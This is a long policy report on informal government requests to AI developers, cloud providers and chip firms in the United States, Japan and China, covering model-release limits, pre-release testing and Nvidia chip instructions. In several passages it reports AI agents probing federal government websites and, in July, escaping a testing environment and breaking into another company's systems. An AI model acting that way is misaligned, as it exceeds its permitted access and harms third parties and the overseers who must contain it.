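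Bloomberg's source said that 20 partners would use the model through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for accessing AI models. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* repeated both details. OpenAI's announcement instead mentions access through its programming interface and its coding tool, Codex. Perhaps partners could use either route, or the plan may have changed in the two days between the staff meeting and the launch.

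If the partners did use Bedrock, Amazon was helping to carry out a restriction that the government had requested from another company. Amazon can admit customers one at a time because it sells access to the model itself, not just to chips. There is no report that an official asked Amazon to do anything. An official who has persuaded the developer probably doesn't need to ask the cloud company too, because the developer can decide whom its distributor may serve.

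OpenAI said publicly on 26 June that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step. Altman had told staff much the same in his memo and hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

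OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, which was roughly the timetable it had hoped for. Altman was now more complimentary. The day after OpenAI announced the wide release, he told CNBC, "I thought it was a very productive process," and added that there were things to learn for next time. He may well have meant it, since two weeks is a short delay. But OpenAI would soon have another model to release, and he was unlikely to criticize on television the officials who would look at it.

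The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release the model. Axios nevertheless described both OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models as getting a nod from the government first. Altman's memo was about access during the preview, so the White House's statement is easier to reconcile with it if the statement covers only the general release. The statement is harder to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for agencies to approve the model before OpenAI offered it more broadly.

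### What happened to the short-term step

Customer-by-customer approval continued after the preview. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies and organisations got access to frontier models from both developers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays CNBC's report that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, required government approval. The White House called participation voluntary.

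"Voluntary" could mean that a developer is free to run its programme without the government, or only that it is free to decide whether to have a programme at all. If a company can add a partner after officials have said no, their approval is only advice. CNBC's two unnamed sources evidently thought it was more than that, but their accounts are not much evidence of what would have happened to a company that went ahead anyway.

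In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cited another outlet's report. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes sense if a new model can find holes in American systems that nobody has fixed yet. But testers also look for dangers in the model itself, and delaying their work leaves the developer less time to act on what they find.

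### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. Its agreements with developers are voluntary and give officials early access to models without a separate request for each one.

The arrangement began under President Biden in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the centre, which then had a different name. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated the terms to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) joined on 5 May 2026. Biden had also issued an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results. Trump scrapped that requirement, which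 left the government more reliant on the agreements.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which developers give CAISI their models before public release so that it can test capabilities that matter for national security. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI can also test the models again after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

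Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An ordinary commercial model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, which prevents testers from learning how much it could have helped. The version without safeguards is closer to what an attacker would have after stealing the model or bypassing its refusals. It is also more dangerous to share, so developers are placing considerable trust in CAISI.

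CAISI doesn't block releases under these agreements, but its reviews could still affect how and when a model reaches the public, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) pointed out. If testers found a serious problem a week before launch, the developer could lawfully release the model anyway. But if the model then caused harm, the government would know that the developer had been warned, so most companies would probably delay for a week.

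The companies and the administration also argued over how long officials should have to review a model. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) reports that some developers wanted around 14 days, while one draft of Trump's executive order allowed up to 90. The order he eventually signed gave officials 30 days.

CAISI is small for this job. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do what Trump's AI action plan expected of it, Axios reported. Its operating budget was $15 million. The administration also had trouble deciding who should run the government's testing. In April it was bringing in Collin Burns, an Anthropic researcher, to lead an office that evaluates the best AI models (evidently CAISI), but then abruptly hired someone else. One of the Journal's sources said that top White House officials hadn't known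 about the plan to hire Burns and didn't want anyone from a leading AI company in a job working closely with those companies.

Gold and Holmes reported on 21 May that the public announcement of the May agreements was no longer on the Commerce Department's website. NIST's website has a copy dated 5 May, so either the department had removed only its own copy or someone later put the announcement back.

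### The pressure on Meta

After the May agreements, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to share its models for review. On 23 June the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing it to do so. The Times cited four people familiar with the request, which officials had made by email and which was supposed to be confidential, according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

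The administration was therefore privately pushing a company to volunteer. Such pressure makes the number of signatories a poor guide to how many companies wanted to sign. Refusing also became harder once every major competitor had agreed. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. It's unclear whether it ever did.

Meta continued to deal with the White House about testing. Officials invited it and other companies to a meeting on 4 August about new voluntary tests meant to measure how well the most advanced models could hack. A White House official said the details were final but didn't explain how the government would report results, what it would measure or whether the public would see any of it, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026).

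OpenAI used the occasion to ask the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI safety specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing. NIST had announced in May that CAISI was already the industry's main point of contact for testing, but in June the White House made the request about GPT-5.6 while Commerce issued the order to Anthropic. Gold reported that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge. Dealing with one office instead of three makes it easier for a company to comply and to know when it has finished.

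### Has anyone asked for a smaller training run?

All these requests concern models that already exist. An official who thinks an unfinished model will be dangerous could ask the cloud company renting out the chips to stop the training run, delay it or provide less capacity.

As of early autumn 2026, there appears to be no public report of a US official asking a cloud provider to limit a named training run. Training competes with serving customers for the same chips, so officials who feared a shortage during the dispute over Mythos could have suggested that Anthropic train less, but nobody has reported that they did.

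Developers themselves decided to pause training. In late September OpenAI said it would pause training its latest models after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had behaved unexpectedly while accessing federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses AI model training after agents probe government websites* (Condon, 2026) presents this as the company's decision. Altman did the same on television on 29 September, saying that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model" (AP, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). There is no sign that officials asked for the August pauses either.

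US officials probably contacted OpenAI, since the agents had visited government websites, among other places. But a complaint about a website is different from a request to stop training. Even if someone did suggest a pause, OpenAI may already have been about to announce one.

In public, the administration said the opposite. On 20 September, Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on Fox News that companies that believed they were building something unsafe could just stop and didn't need anyone to force them. (*白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed the interview from Business Insider.) Nine days later, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

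Kratsios's office was one of the two that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, a finished model. But when companies talked about slowing down the development of new models, he told them that it was up to them. His remark applied only to a company that already thought it should stop, so it wasn't quite a request to do so. He also said that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before, so his answer in private could be different.

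How much should one conclude from the lack of reports? That depends on how many people would know about a request and have a reason to mention it:

| Request | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|
| Asking a developer to limit a release | Its staff, the chosen partners and every customer left out |
| Asking a developer to withhold a model from testers | Its staff and the testers |
| Asking a developer to shrink a training run | Its executives and the researchers working on the run |
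| Asking a cloud provider to shrink a customer's training run | A few executives at the provider, while the customer might see only a delay |

The requests about Mythos, GPT-5.6, Meta's models and the British testers all reached the press within about five months, even though officials wanted at least the request to Meta kept confidential. If officials had often asked for smaller training runs, someone would probably have told the press. But a single private call to a cloud company could easily have gone unnoticed, especially if the provider then blamed a chip shortage.

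Other officials acted openly after the summer's incidents, mostly to seek information. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack, and the House of Representatives' cybersecurity committee asked Altman for a briefing.

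In late September, Florida's attorney general went much further and asked a court to order OpenAI to halt model development, on the grounds that the company couldn't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). This is the clearest public attempt by an American official to stop a developer from building models. Unlike an informal request, the order would be binding if granted, though OpenAI can argue against it in court first.

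The White House's voluntary accord with the industry comes closer to the training process. Members of the administration's AI task force later met the companies that had signed it: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for controls meant to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and each company aimed to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. Nvidia and Google both supply compute to other developers, but none of the reported milestones involves rationing it or limiting the size of a training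 run.

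## How do China and Japan steer companies by request?

Japan calls such requests *gyōsei shidō*, or administrative guidance, and governs them under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993. The Act defines guidance broadly, as advice, recommendations and other acts by which an agency, within its own field, asks particular people to do or not do something without making a formal decision. The definition would cover a call asking a cloud company to drop a customer, but probably not a speech telling the whole industry to be careful.

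By the time the statute arrived, Japanese officials had been giving guidance for decades, and they had strong means of making companies listen.

### Import permits and bank loans

Japan was short of foreign currency for years after the Second World War, so the government rationed it. A firm that wanted to import a commodity had to apply to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) for the currency to pay for it. If MITI then advised the firm to produce less, the firm had a reason to comply even without an explicit threat, because MITI would also decide its next application. Licences could give MITI the same leverage. Under a 1962 law, MITI could reject plans for new oil refineries, and it also advised refiners on how much to produce.

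Much of this guidance helped companies avoid competing with each other. The American occupation had left Japan with a strict antimonopoly law. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI*, a law review article, lists administrative guidance among the ways cartels became legal, or at least tolerated, after the occupation ended in 1952.

The Bank of Japan used a similar practice, called window guidance, to control credit. It told commercial banks how much they could lend. The banks had no legal duty to obey, but they relied on the central bank for loans. This worked while Japanese companies had few other places to borrow. In the 1980s, deregulation gave those companies access to bond markets and foreign lenders, and the guidance lost much of its force. A request to a handful of cloud companies would also lose force if their customers could easily rent chips elsewhere.

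### The steel company that refused

When demand for steel fell in 1965, Japan's six big producers agreed to cut production to 90% of its rate in the six months to March. One of them, Sumitomo Metals, had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others, so it wanted the quotas to exclude exports. It cooperated for a few months, then announced in November that it would stop.

MITI told Sumitomo to cut production anyway. On 19 November a vice-minister, Sahashi Shigeru, announced that the ministry would limit the company's imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

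Historians disagree about whether Sumitomo or MITI won. In the usual account, which the legal scholar Frank Upham told in most detail, Sumitomo gave in. Its president visited the other steelmakers in December and promised to cooperate, and Japanese businesses learned what MITI could do to a company that refused.

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, concluded from newspapers of the time that MITI had lost. Sumitomo had two months' supply of coal in reserve and planned to exceed its quota by about 10%. If MITI gave it only enough coal for the quota, Sumitomo would draw a tenth of a month's supply from the reserve each month, so the reserve would last 20 months. To empty it in half a year, MITI would have had to withhold a third of the coal. Sumitomo said that it would then import pig iron instead, which needed no permit.

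MITI never tried. It allotted Sumitomo all the coal the company needed for its quota, and in January it agreed not to count exports toward the quota. Sumitomo had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons in the last quarter of 1965, but 55,000 of those tons were exports, so the industry deducted only the other 33,000 from Sumitomo's next quota. The following August, Sumitomo announced that it would ignore any limits that continued into October, and MITI ended the limits within days.

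This is convincing about the threat, but it's a stretch to say that Sumitomo simply won. The company still took a cut for its extra domestic sales and stayed under a quota for another seven months. Miwa and Ramseyer also use the case to support the much larger claim that Japanese bureaucrats never had an industrial policy to enforce, which one steel dispute isn't enough to establish.

The threat failed largely because Sumitomo had a stockpile and a substitute. An AI developer that rents its chips can't stockpile computing time, so a cut in supply would hurt it immediately.

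The request originated with the steelmakers, who had brought MITI in because they thought its endorsement would bind all of them to the cartel and protect them from antitrust prosecution. Much of the pressure on the company came from its rivals, though an outsider would have seen the ministry applying it.

### What the courts made of guidance

Upham thought Japanese courts could do little about guidance, because they reviewed only acts that directly settled somebody's legal rights. Miwa and Ramseyer answer that a company can ignore the guidance. The ministry must then give up or take a formal step that a court can review, such as refusing a permit.

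In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that MITI, Japan's trade ministry, had illegally refused an export permit to a Japanese group that wanted to show industrial equipment at trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. Some of the equipment was on the list of COCOM, an unofficial arrangement through which the United States and its allies kept sensitive technology from communist countries. The court accepted that the United States might retaliate and hurt the Japanese economy. But the export statute let MITI consider only direct economic reasons, which did not include American displeasure.

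Local governments lost more heavily in court. Musashino, a suburb of Tokyo, asked property developers to contribute to its schools and refused to supply water to one that wouldn't. A court convicted the mayor for the refusal, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1989. In a 1985 case, the Supreme Court held that a local government owed damages if it delayed a permit because a developer had rejected its guidance.

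Companies also risked prosecution if they followed requests from Japan's trade ministry, MITI. In the early 1970s, oil refiners cut production and fixed prices with MITI's help. In 1980, a court convicted them of breaking antitrust law, reasoning that they could have ignored MITI's advice because it wasn't binding. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984.

### What the 1993 law requires

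If an official at a Japanese ministry phones a cloud company and asks it to stop serving a customer, the official must follow Articles 32 to 36-2 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Japanese Law Translation, a government website, provides these articles in English.

Article 32 requires the official to stay within the ministry's field and rely only on the company's voluntary cooperation. The official must not treat a company worse for refusing. Under Article 35, the official must make clear what the request is, what it is for and who is responsible for it. If the company asks for this in writing, the official must provide it unless doing so would cause "special hindrance to administrative affairs". The official also needn't put the request in writing if the company could do what was asked on the spot or already has the same request in writing.

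The Act has separate rules for officials who bring up a company's licence. If the ministry can't or doesn't intend to use its licensing power, Article 34 forbids the official to force compliance by hinting that it could. If the official says the ministry could use the power, Article 35 requires the official to cite the legal provision, state its requirements and explain why the case meets them. But an official who relies on the company to remember the licence, without mentioning it, breaks neither rule, and much of the old leverage worked this way.

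Article 33 gives some extra protection to companies with a pending application. Once an applicant has said that it won't comply with a request to withdraw or change its application, officials may not obstruct its rights by continuing to press the request.

Under Article 36, an agency that plans to make the same kind of request to several companies must first publish guidelines, again unless that would cause special hindrance. So a ministry couldn't quietly call the five largest cloud companies one after another without at least claiming that exception.

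Under Article 36-2, a recipient may also ask the agency to suspend its guidance, and the agency must then investigate. This right applies only when the guidance has a basis in statute and asks the recipient to correct a violation of the law. A company that has broken no law can't use it when an official asks for a favour.

The chapter contains no penalty for officials who ignore these rules. It also doesn't apply to guidance from local governments, although the worst of the court cases had involved them. Article 46 only requires local governments to "endeavor" to take measures in the same spirit.

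Nobody seems to have measured how well the rules work, for example by counting how often companies ask for a written copy. The court cases above concern conduct from before the Act, so they show that judges already protected some companies that refused, but they can't show that the Act added much. Companies still comply with requests they could lawfully refuse. In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima disaster, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to shut down its Hamaoka nuclear plant. The company agreed within days, although he had no legal power to order the shutdown. But he made the request in public, so everyone knew who had asked and for what.

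### China's instructions on Nvidia chips

China's central bank adopted window guidance in the 1990s, and Chinese companies now use the term for oral instructions from other regulators too. Starting in the summer of 2025, officials gave a series of instructions about Nvidia's chips. Almost everything known about these instructions comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The main exception came on 31 July 2025, soon after the US government signalled that Nvidia could resume selling its H20 chip. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, including "backdoors" that might let someone track it or shut it down remotely. The agency published a notice of the summons and cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

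What followed was less open:

| Date | Reported instruction | Who gave it | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Nvidia must explain alleged flaws in the H20 | Cyberspace Administration | Published notice |
| August 2025 | Companies should avoid the H20, above all for government work | Cyberspace Administration, industry ministry and state planning agency | Unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | Companies should stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel orders | Cyberspace Administration | Unnamed sources |
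| November 2025 | New data centres with state funding should use only Chinese chips | Regulators | Unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | Companies should not buy the H200 unless necessary | Officials, agency not named | Unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | The H200 may not enter the country | Customs authorities | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Some companies may buy a limited number of H200s | Officials, agency not named | Unnamed sources |

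The Financial Times reported the instruction to cancel the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The instruction on data centres, which Reuters reported, went further than the others because it required projects less than 30% complete to remove chips they had already installed. But the government was funding these data centres, so the instruction was closer to a condition of that funding than to a request.

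In January 2026, as Washington prepared to publish its rule on H200 exports, Beijing gave two instructions within about a week, the first asking some companies to stop ordering the chips. *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips* (Agarwal, 2026) relayed a report that officials feared companies would rush to stockpile the chips before the government decided on them. American officials had the same problem in 2023, when they asked ASML to hold back machines before a ban took full effect.

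On 13 January, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", according to a Reuters report carried in Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*. Officials gave no reasons and didn't indicate whether the measure was formal or temporary. The reports of the two January instructions, one to the companies and one to customs agents, each relied on three sources, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). The customs authority, the industry ministry and the planning agency didn't respond to Reuters.

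A company told to buy only what is necessary can argue about what it needs, but it has no choice when customs agents turn its chips back at the border. The customs instruction was therefore an unpublished but binding import restriction, much as an is-informed letter is a binding export restriction that the public may never see.

It's also unclear what Beijing wanted. Analysts suggested it was protecting Chinese chipmakers, or saving the H200 as leverage for President Trump's planned visit in April. An unwritten instruction suits both aims, since officials can relax it without repealing anything.

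Nvidia had to guess whether Beijing approved of its sales. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in January that the company was treating purchase orders as a sign of approval instead of waiting for an announcement. At the same time, Agarwal reports, Nvidia demanded full payment upfront for orders that customers couldn't cancel. Those terms shifted the risk of an unwritten policy to the Chinese buyers, who had at least some chance of asking an official what the policy was.

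### What the companies bought

Beijing relented a little in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000, about a tenth of what Chinese companies had ordered by January. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to relieve a shortage of chips for training AI models while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials reportedly wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

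Chip deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By then China was licensing imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep outside the mainland most of the chips Washington had licensed for it. In November the new US rule on remote access made it harder to supply data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, so these companies now faced Chinese limits on chips in the mainland and US limits on chips elsewhere.

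By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, two people told Reuters (published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). At the $27,000 per chip reported in January, they would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of sales to China from the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200, for the quarter ending in late October. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold, or the sources' figure may be too high.

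Chips were also scarce in the unofficial market. CNA reports that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers were getting chips through intermediaries, so the instructions hadn't stopped the trade entirely.

By October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, mainly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia told partners that it might deliver only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, so companies may have ordered far more than they expected to get. The card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which officials had told companies to cancel a year earlier. No published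 document shows whether Beijing had changed its mind about chips of that class or the companies were betting that it would.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* noted that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why. Two obvious possible reasons are Beijing's refusal to let the chips in and pressure from the US government, which had published its rule on remote access the day before. Nvidia has said on the record that "China's own limit on US imports" restricts American firms, which at least confirms that a limit exists.

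### How the two compare with the United States

| | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone record the request? | Officials must put it in writing if the recipient asks, with exceptions | No general duty to do so | Officials published the Nvidia summons but not the buying instructions |
| Does the law protect refusal? | The 1993 Act forbids reprisals | No general rule against reprisals, though free-speech law forbids some threats | No known protection |
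| Who can challenge it? | The recipient, mostly after a formal step follows | Usually someone whom a final agency action harms, or a speaker who alleges coercion | Courts don't review administrative guidance |

The United States looks much more open than China about its H200 policy. Washington published its conditions in the Federal Register on 15 January (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026), the same week that Chinese officials were giving theirs orally. In November a congressional committee released data on individual US licences, which showed that by May the Commerce Department had allowed four Chinese companies to buy 272,000 AI chips, including 150,000 for Tencent (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). China has released nothing similar about its import approvals.

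But those American records exist because the decisions were formal. The White House's request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 became public through a leak and then the company's announcement, and officials wanted to keep their request to Meta confidential. Informal requests like these are better documented in the United States than in China mainly because American companies and officials talk to the press more freely and reporters can publish what they hear.

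Legal protection for companies that refuse requests is harder to compare, because a law against reprisals helps only a company that can prove a reprisal took place. A Japanese ministry that denies a company a licence six months after the company refused a request will have another reason to give. Still, a Japanese company can point to a rule that the official has broken. An American company usually has to show that the later decision was unlawful on other grounds, and a Chinese company would be arguing with a government that also decides whether its next shipment may enter the country.

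Chinese courts offer little help to companies that want to challenge informal requests. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court said that courts should not accept administrative lawsuits over administrative guidance. A company could argue that an instruction amounting to a ban isn't guidance, but it would probably need to prove what officials said at a meeting that produced no document.

In all three countries, people affected by a request made to someone else have little recourse. Nvidia lost sales because of instructions that Chinese officials gave to its customers, and would-be users of GPT-5.6 had to wait because of a request to OpenAI. In Japan, only the person who received the guidance has the right to ask for its suspension. Miwa and Ramseyer report one unusual remedy for Japanese residents, however. When a city had to pay damages because of its mayor's guidance, local citizens could sue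 the mayor to make him repay the city.

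## Why do companies agree, and do they keep to what they agreed?

Sumitomo could defy Japan's trade ministry because it had coal in reserve and had worked out how long the coal would last. Most companies that receive a request have to make a similar estimate with worse information.

A company complies if

*C < pL + B*

where C is what complying costs the company, p is the chance that officials punish a refusal, L is what the company loses if they do, and B is the value of the goodwill it earns by agreeing.

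In an invented example, an official asks a cloud provider to withhold 20,000 AI chips from one customer for 30 days. The customer would have paid $36 million for those 14.4 million chip-hours, at $2.50 each. If other customers will rent all the chips at $2.20 an hour, the provider loses 30 cents per chip-hour, so C is about $4.3 million.

Suppose the provider also does $1 billion of business with the government and sees a 2% risk of losing all of it if it refuses. The expected loss, pL, is $20 million, so the provider agrees even if goodwill is worth nothing to it. It would still agree at a risk of 0.5%. An official doesn't have to threaten anyone, because a large supplier will worry about even a very small chance of losing the government's business.

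If no one else rented the chips, C would be the full $36 million, and the provider would refuse unless it valued the goodwill at more than $16 million. It breaks even if it can rent out about half of them. Providers should therefore be most willing to help when chips are scarce, which is also when the customer will find it hardest to get them elsewhere.

This calculation doesn't include the customer's lost training time. If the accelerators are Nvidia H100s, the customer loses about a sixth of the computing it would need for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A developer racing to release a model might value that month at far more than $36 million. The official doesn't bear this loss, and the provider does only if its contract makes it compensate the customer.

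p and L are guesses, and a company revises them when it sees what happens to others. Within two weeks of the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, for example, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. C also depends on competitors. A cloud company that drops a customer on its own may lose that customer to a rival for good, but it risks much less if officials have asked every rival to do the same.

### What officials can withhold

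Export licences give officials their most direct leverage over chip sellers. For example, when the US government wanted a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue, it was also deciding on Nvidia's licences.

Government contracts probably matter more to cloud companies and developers. In May 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Officials can also take such business away. Earlier that year, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. That dispute was over contract terms, not an informal request, but other suppliers could see what might happen if they refused one.

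The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department can sue to block mergers. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now also helps lead the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to Hindustan Times. So one of the people making the task force's requests heads an agency that could sue to block a company's next acquisition. There is no evidence that Ferguson has linked the task force's requests to merger cases.

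Tariffs are useful as leverage mainly because importers that depend on exemptions have a reason to stay on good terms with whoever grants them. In August 2025 Trump said that he would put a tariff of about 100% on imported chips but exempt companies that were building factories in the United States or had promised to.

The evidence is weakest for power and permits. A new data centre needs land, planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid. State and local authorities control most of these, and residents in many places oppose data centres over electricity demand and utility bills. The federal government can help, and in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. Officials could quietly delay that help for a company that had annoyed them, and the company would have trouble telling this from ordinary bureaucratic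 delay.

These powers exist, but it is much harder to show that an official used one to get a company to agree. The H20 deal and the tariff exemptions were fairly open bargains, but there seems to be no documented case of an AI company granting an informal request because it feared trouble over merger review or permits.

### The weakest link

The legal scholar Seth Kreimer described a similar problem with online speech in *Censorship by Proxy* (2006). A government that has trouble reaching a speaker can pressure the companies that carry the speech, and Kreimer argued that these intermediaries are often the weakest link. An internet provider earns very little from any one customer's website, but carrying it could lead to prosecution or bad publicity, so the provider is quick to drop the customer. It may also block lawful material, because examining the material costs more than carrying it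 is worth.

Under a Pennsylvania law passed in 2002, the state attorney general's office sent internet providers informal notices, without a court order, telling them to block websites containing child pornography. The providers mostly complied, but they used crude blocking methods. In 2004 a federal court found that the effort to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones.

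The companies selling Nvidia's chips were similarly overcautious in November 2026, when they reportedly warned neoclouds against renting any capacity to Chinese companies.

Kreimer's argument is weaker when one customer provides much of an intermediary's income. CoreWeave earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. It would be very unlikely to drop Microsoft because of an informal request, though it might drop a small start-up. Informal requests to cloud companies are therefore probably most effective against customers that bring in little revenue.

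### Innocent reasons to agree

A company may want what the official wants. Anthropic decided to keep Mythos from the general public before any official is known to have objected to its customer list. A request changes nothing if the company would have done the same thing anyway, and C is then zero or negative.

The official may also know more than the company does. An intelligence agency might have learned that a customer is a front for a foreign army, which a cloud provider couldn't learn from billing records. Most providers would want to drop that customer and would be grateful for the warning. But a provider usually can't check what the official tells it, so it would react the same way if the information were wrong.

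Companies also agree to requests to avoid being regulated by law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House announced its accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them. A company that likes this arrangement has a reason to make it look successful.

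A voluntary agreement may only postpone legislation. The accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories would then have helped write the first draft of that law, which may be what some of them want.

Companies that cooperate can also bargain over the terms. Some industry officials pushed for a shorter review period before Trump signed his June order on model reviews, and the signed order allows a third of the time proposed in the May draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

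A company that officials don't consult has to accept terms that others negotiated. In August the White House discussed the treatment of frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Smaller AI labs were unhappy that the resulting rules stayed private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

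Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons persuaded a company, because a company that agreed out of fear may issue the same press release as one that agreed enthusiastically. Executives' remarks to their own staff are better evidence. Sam Altman's reported remarks to OpenAI's staff about GPT-5.6 allowed for disagreement with the administration, so shared aims probably weren't the company's only reason for agreeing.

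### What became of the 2023 promises?

Officials can easily check whether a company has granted a request to withhold 20,000 chips, because the customer either has the chips or doesn't. A promise to take security seriously is harder to check. The company gets the goodwill as soon as it signs, but bears the expense only if it later does the work. If officials can't tell whether it did the work, there is almost no chance it will be punished for failing to.

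The best test so far concerns voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the commitments.

The companies made eight commitments. They promised to test their models for dangers by attacking them as an adversary would (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Finally, they agreed to mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such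 as cancer and climate change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks what the 16 companies had done against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the text of the commitments. One indicator, for example, is whether the company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The paper uses only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and excludes leaks and press reports.

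Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A 24% disagreement rate is high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. The scores for the four signatories that supply the most compute to others were:

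| Commitment | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia | Average of all 16 |
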